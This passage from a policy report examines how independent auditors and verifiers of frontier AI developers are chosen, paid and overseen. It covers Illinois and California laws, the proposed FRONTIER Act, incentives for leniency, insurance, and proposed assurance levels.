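| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Not spelled out for IVOs | The Commerce Department grants and revokes licences | A summary and a redacted report |
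| White House accord | The company | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, from January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits. The audits are yearly, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

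California requires no audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amended version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although the Institute for Law and AI writes that the bill failed. The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating IVOs, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods and any changes in funding, but they need not report their findings.

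The version the institute describes would have rewarded developers for getting their models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. A lenient certifier would therefore have been very valuable to a developer. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't decide the case.

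AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, and anyone can report misconduct to the state, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. Legislators weakened this safeguard, and the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

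Of the laws enacted so far, Connecticut's pilot comes closest to a regulatory market. According to the Institute for Law and AI, certification by an independent verification organization (IVO) would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it from liability. The institute's account doesn't cover what the state will publish.

Donald Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but CNBC points out that it leaves open how evaluators will be funded, what access they will get and how they will report.

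These differences affect how easily a developer can hide an unfavourable result. In California, a company could commission two voluntary assessments and show investors only the better one, much as bond issuers shop for ratings. Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary, though it can leave out a lot.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be harder to avoid. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee. It would require "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether a developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Smaller developers above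 a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their framework.

The process would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Commerce Department must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
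3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The department can review redactions that look too broad.

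The department gets the report directly, so a developer can't hide it. An IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must also tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use.

But the bill's standard of safety is vague. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Two competent verifiers could weigh the benefits very differently. This gives verifiers the flexibility King wants, but also gives developers a reason to look for an optimistic one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

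Industry has objections too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft drew criticism for its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. But CNBC reports that OpenAI told one of the bill's sponsors it supports the IVO provision.

### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

The Institute for Law and AI argues that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient when developers select and pay them. Credit rating agencies faced the same conflict. Freedman partly agrees with the institute. He told CNBC that, without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

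Supporters rely on the government's power to revoke licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its licence if a model it verified proves too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This could make verifiers more careful, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

Whether the threat works depends on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose each client is worth the same, and a strict report costs the verifier that client. If a lenient report comes to light, the verifier loses its licence and therefore all its clients. With N clients, honesty pays only if

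chance of exposure > 1 / N

If a strict report would make a developer leave only half the time, the chance needed is halved. The table assumes that six developers need a verifier and that the verifiers share them equally.

| Licensed verifiers | Clients each | Chance of exposure needed if a strict report always loses the client | Chance needed if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 17% |
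| 3 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

More competition weakens the threat, because each verifier has fewer other clients to lose. A single verifier would not have this problem, since developers could not go elsewhere, but it would have little reason to improve its tests. The calculation leaves out verifiers that care about more than money and developers that seek a strict verdict to stand out from their rivals. It still suggests that a market with few buyers needs a high chance of exposure.

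Catastrophes are too rare to show whether verifiers' assessments are accurate, so the government would have to recheck them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it doesn't specify how often or require a different verifier to do it.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits after a catastrophe. Victims can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that followed the rules can't be guilty of that. Many organisations might not risk doing the work without this protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

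### Assigned evaluators and pooled funds

None of the laws in the table has the government assign evaluators to developers, although random assignment was part of the package that made audits more honest in Gujarat. Random assignment may be harder to use for AI, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements, whereas an expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in hacking. A regulator could pick evaluators at random within each speciality, once each has several who are qualified. A less drastic rule would let developers choose their evaluator but make them keep the same one for a fixed term, so that evaluators would risk less by writing a strict report.

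If developers paid for evaluation through a pooled fund, they would not pay their own evaluators directly. But developers who controlled the fund could favour lenient evaluators as easily as a single client could. A government could avoid this by collecting a compulsory fee and spending it through a body that developers don't run.

METR's experience suggests that changing who pays isn't enough while developers control access. Some of the new rules limit that control. Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois developers must show auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. MINT Research notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. An evaluator with a legal right to access has less reason to stay on good terms with the developer, if someone enforces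 that right.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk can lose money. For example, if it covers a $1 billion loss and puts the yearly chance of that loss at 0.1% when it is really 1%, it expects to pay an average of $1 million a year, but the true average is $10 million. Insurers therefore have a reason to examine developers carefully and charge unsafe ones more, just as the insurers that fund IIHS have a reason to want safer cars.

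The same numbers show a weakness in this approach. Even at the true rate of 1% a year, the insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰). During that time it could win business from more careful insurers by charging less. Developers would still choose their insurer, so competition could favour the least careful one.

Insurance also covers only part of an extreme disaster. If an accident causes $50 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer bears 2% of the cost and has too little reason to prevent the rest.

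Insurers would also need evidence to set their prices. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers currently have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that verification would help a market for insuring those risks emerge. Insurance may therefore work better alongside independent evaluators than in place of them. Insurers could hire the evaluators themselves, so that whoever chooses an evaluator would lose money if it missed a flaw.

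### Levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a week of prompting a model to an investigation of the whole company, and buyers can't compare audits if they all have the same name. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them.

The first level matches the best current practice, in which auditors mostly examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors need more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials.

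They also want financial ties to be public and audit conclusions to expire when the system changes. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

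Published levels could discourage developers from buying a superficial audit and presenting it as thorough, but they can't stop a lenient auditor from doing a thorough audit and softening the conclusions. The scheme therefore depends on the body that checks the auditors. Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. They know the work well, but their organisations could also gain from greater demand for it.

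Buck questions whether one organisation should both test models and judge the overall evidence, since the two jobs need different skills. Separating them could also make those judging the evidence more independent, because they would have no test results of their own to defend.

Even simple oversight of auditors costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the state's registry at $5–10 million a year. That version would have listed auditors and collected complaints, but not repeated any of the auditors' tests.

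### No results yet

We don't yet have outcome data showing whether any of these arrangements improves AI safety evidence. Illinois' first mandatory audits and California's IVO criteria are both due in 2028. Connecticut's pilot is new, the FRONTIER Act is only a bill, and the White House accord sets no common measure of success. For now, the argument for licensed competition is theoretical, while objections to it draw largely on experience in other industries.

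The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress on the market for verifiers, including how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. The report wouldn't have to cover how often verifiers miss a dangerous flaw. To find that out, the government would have to repeat a sample of their assessments or give them models in which it had planted flaws.
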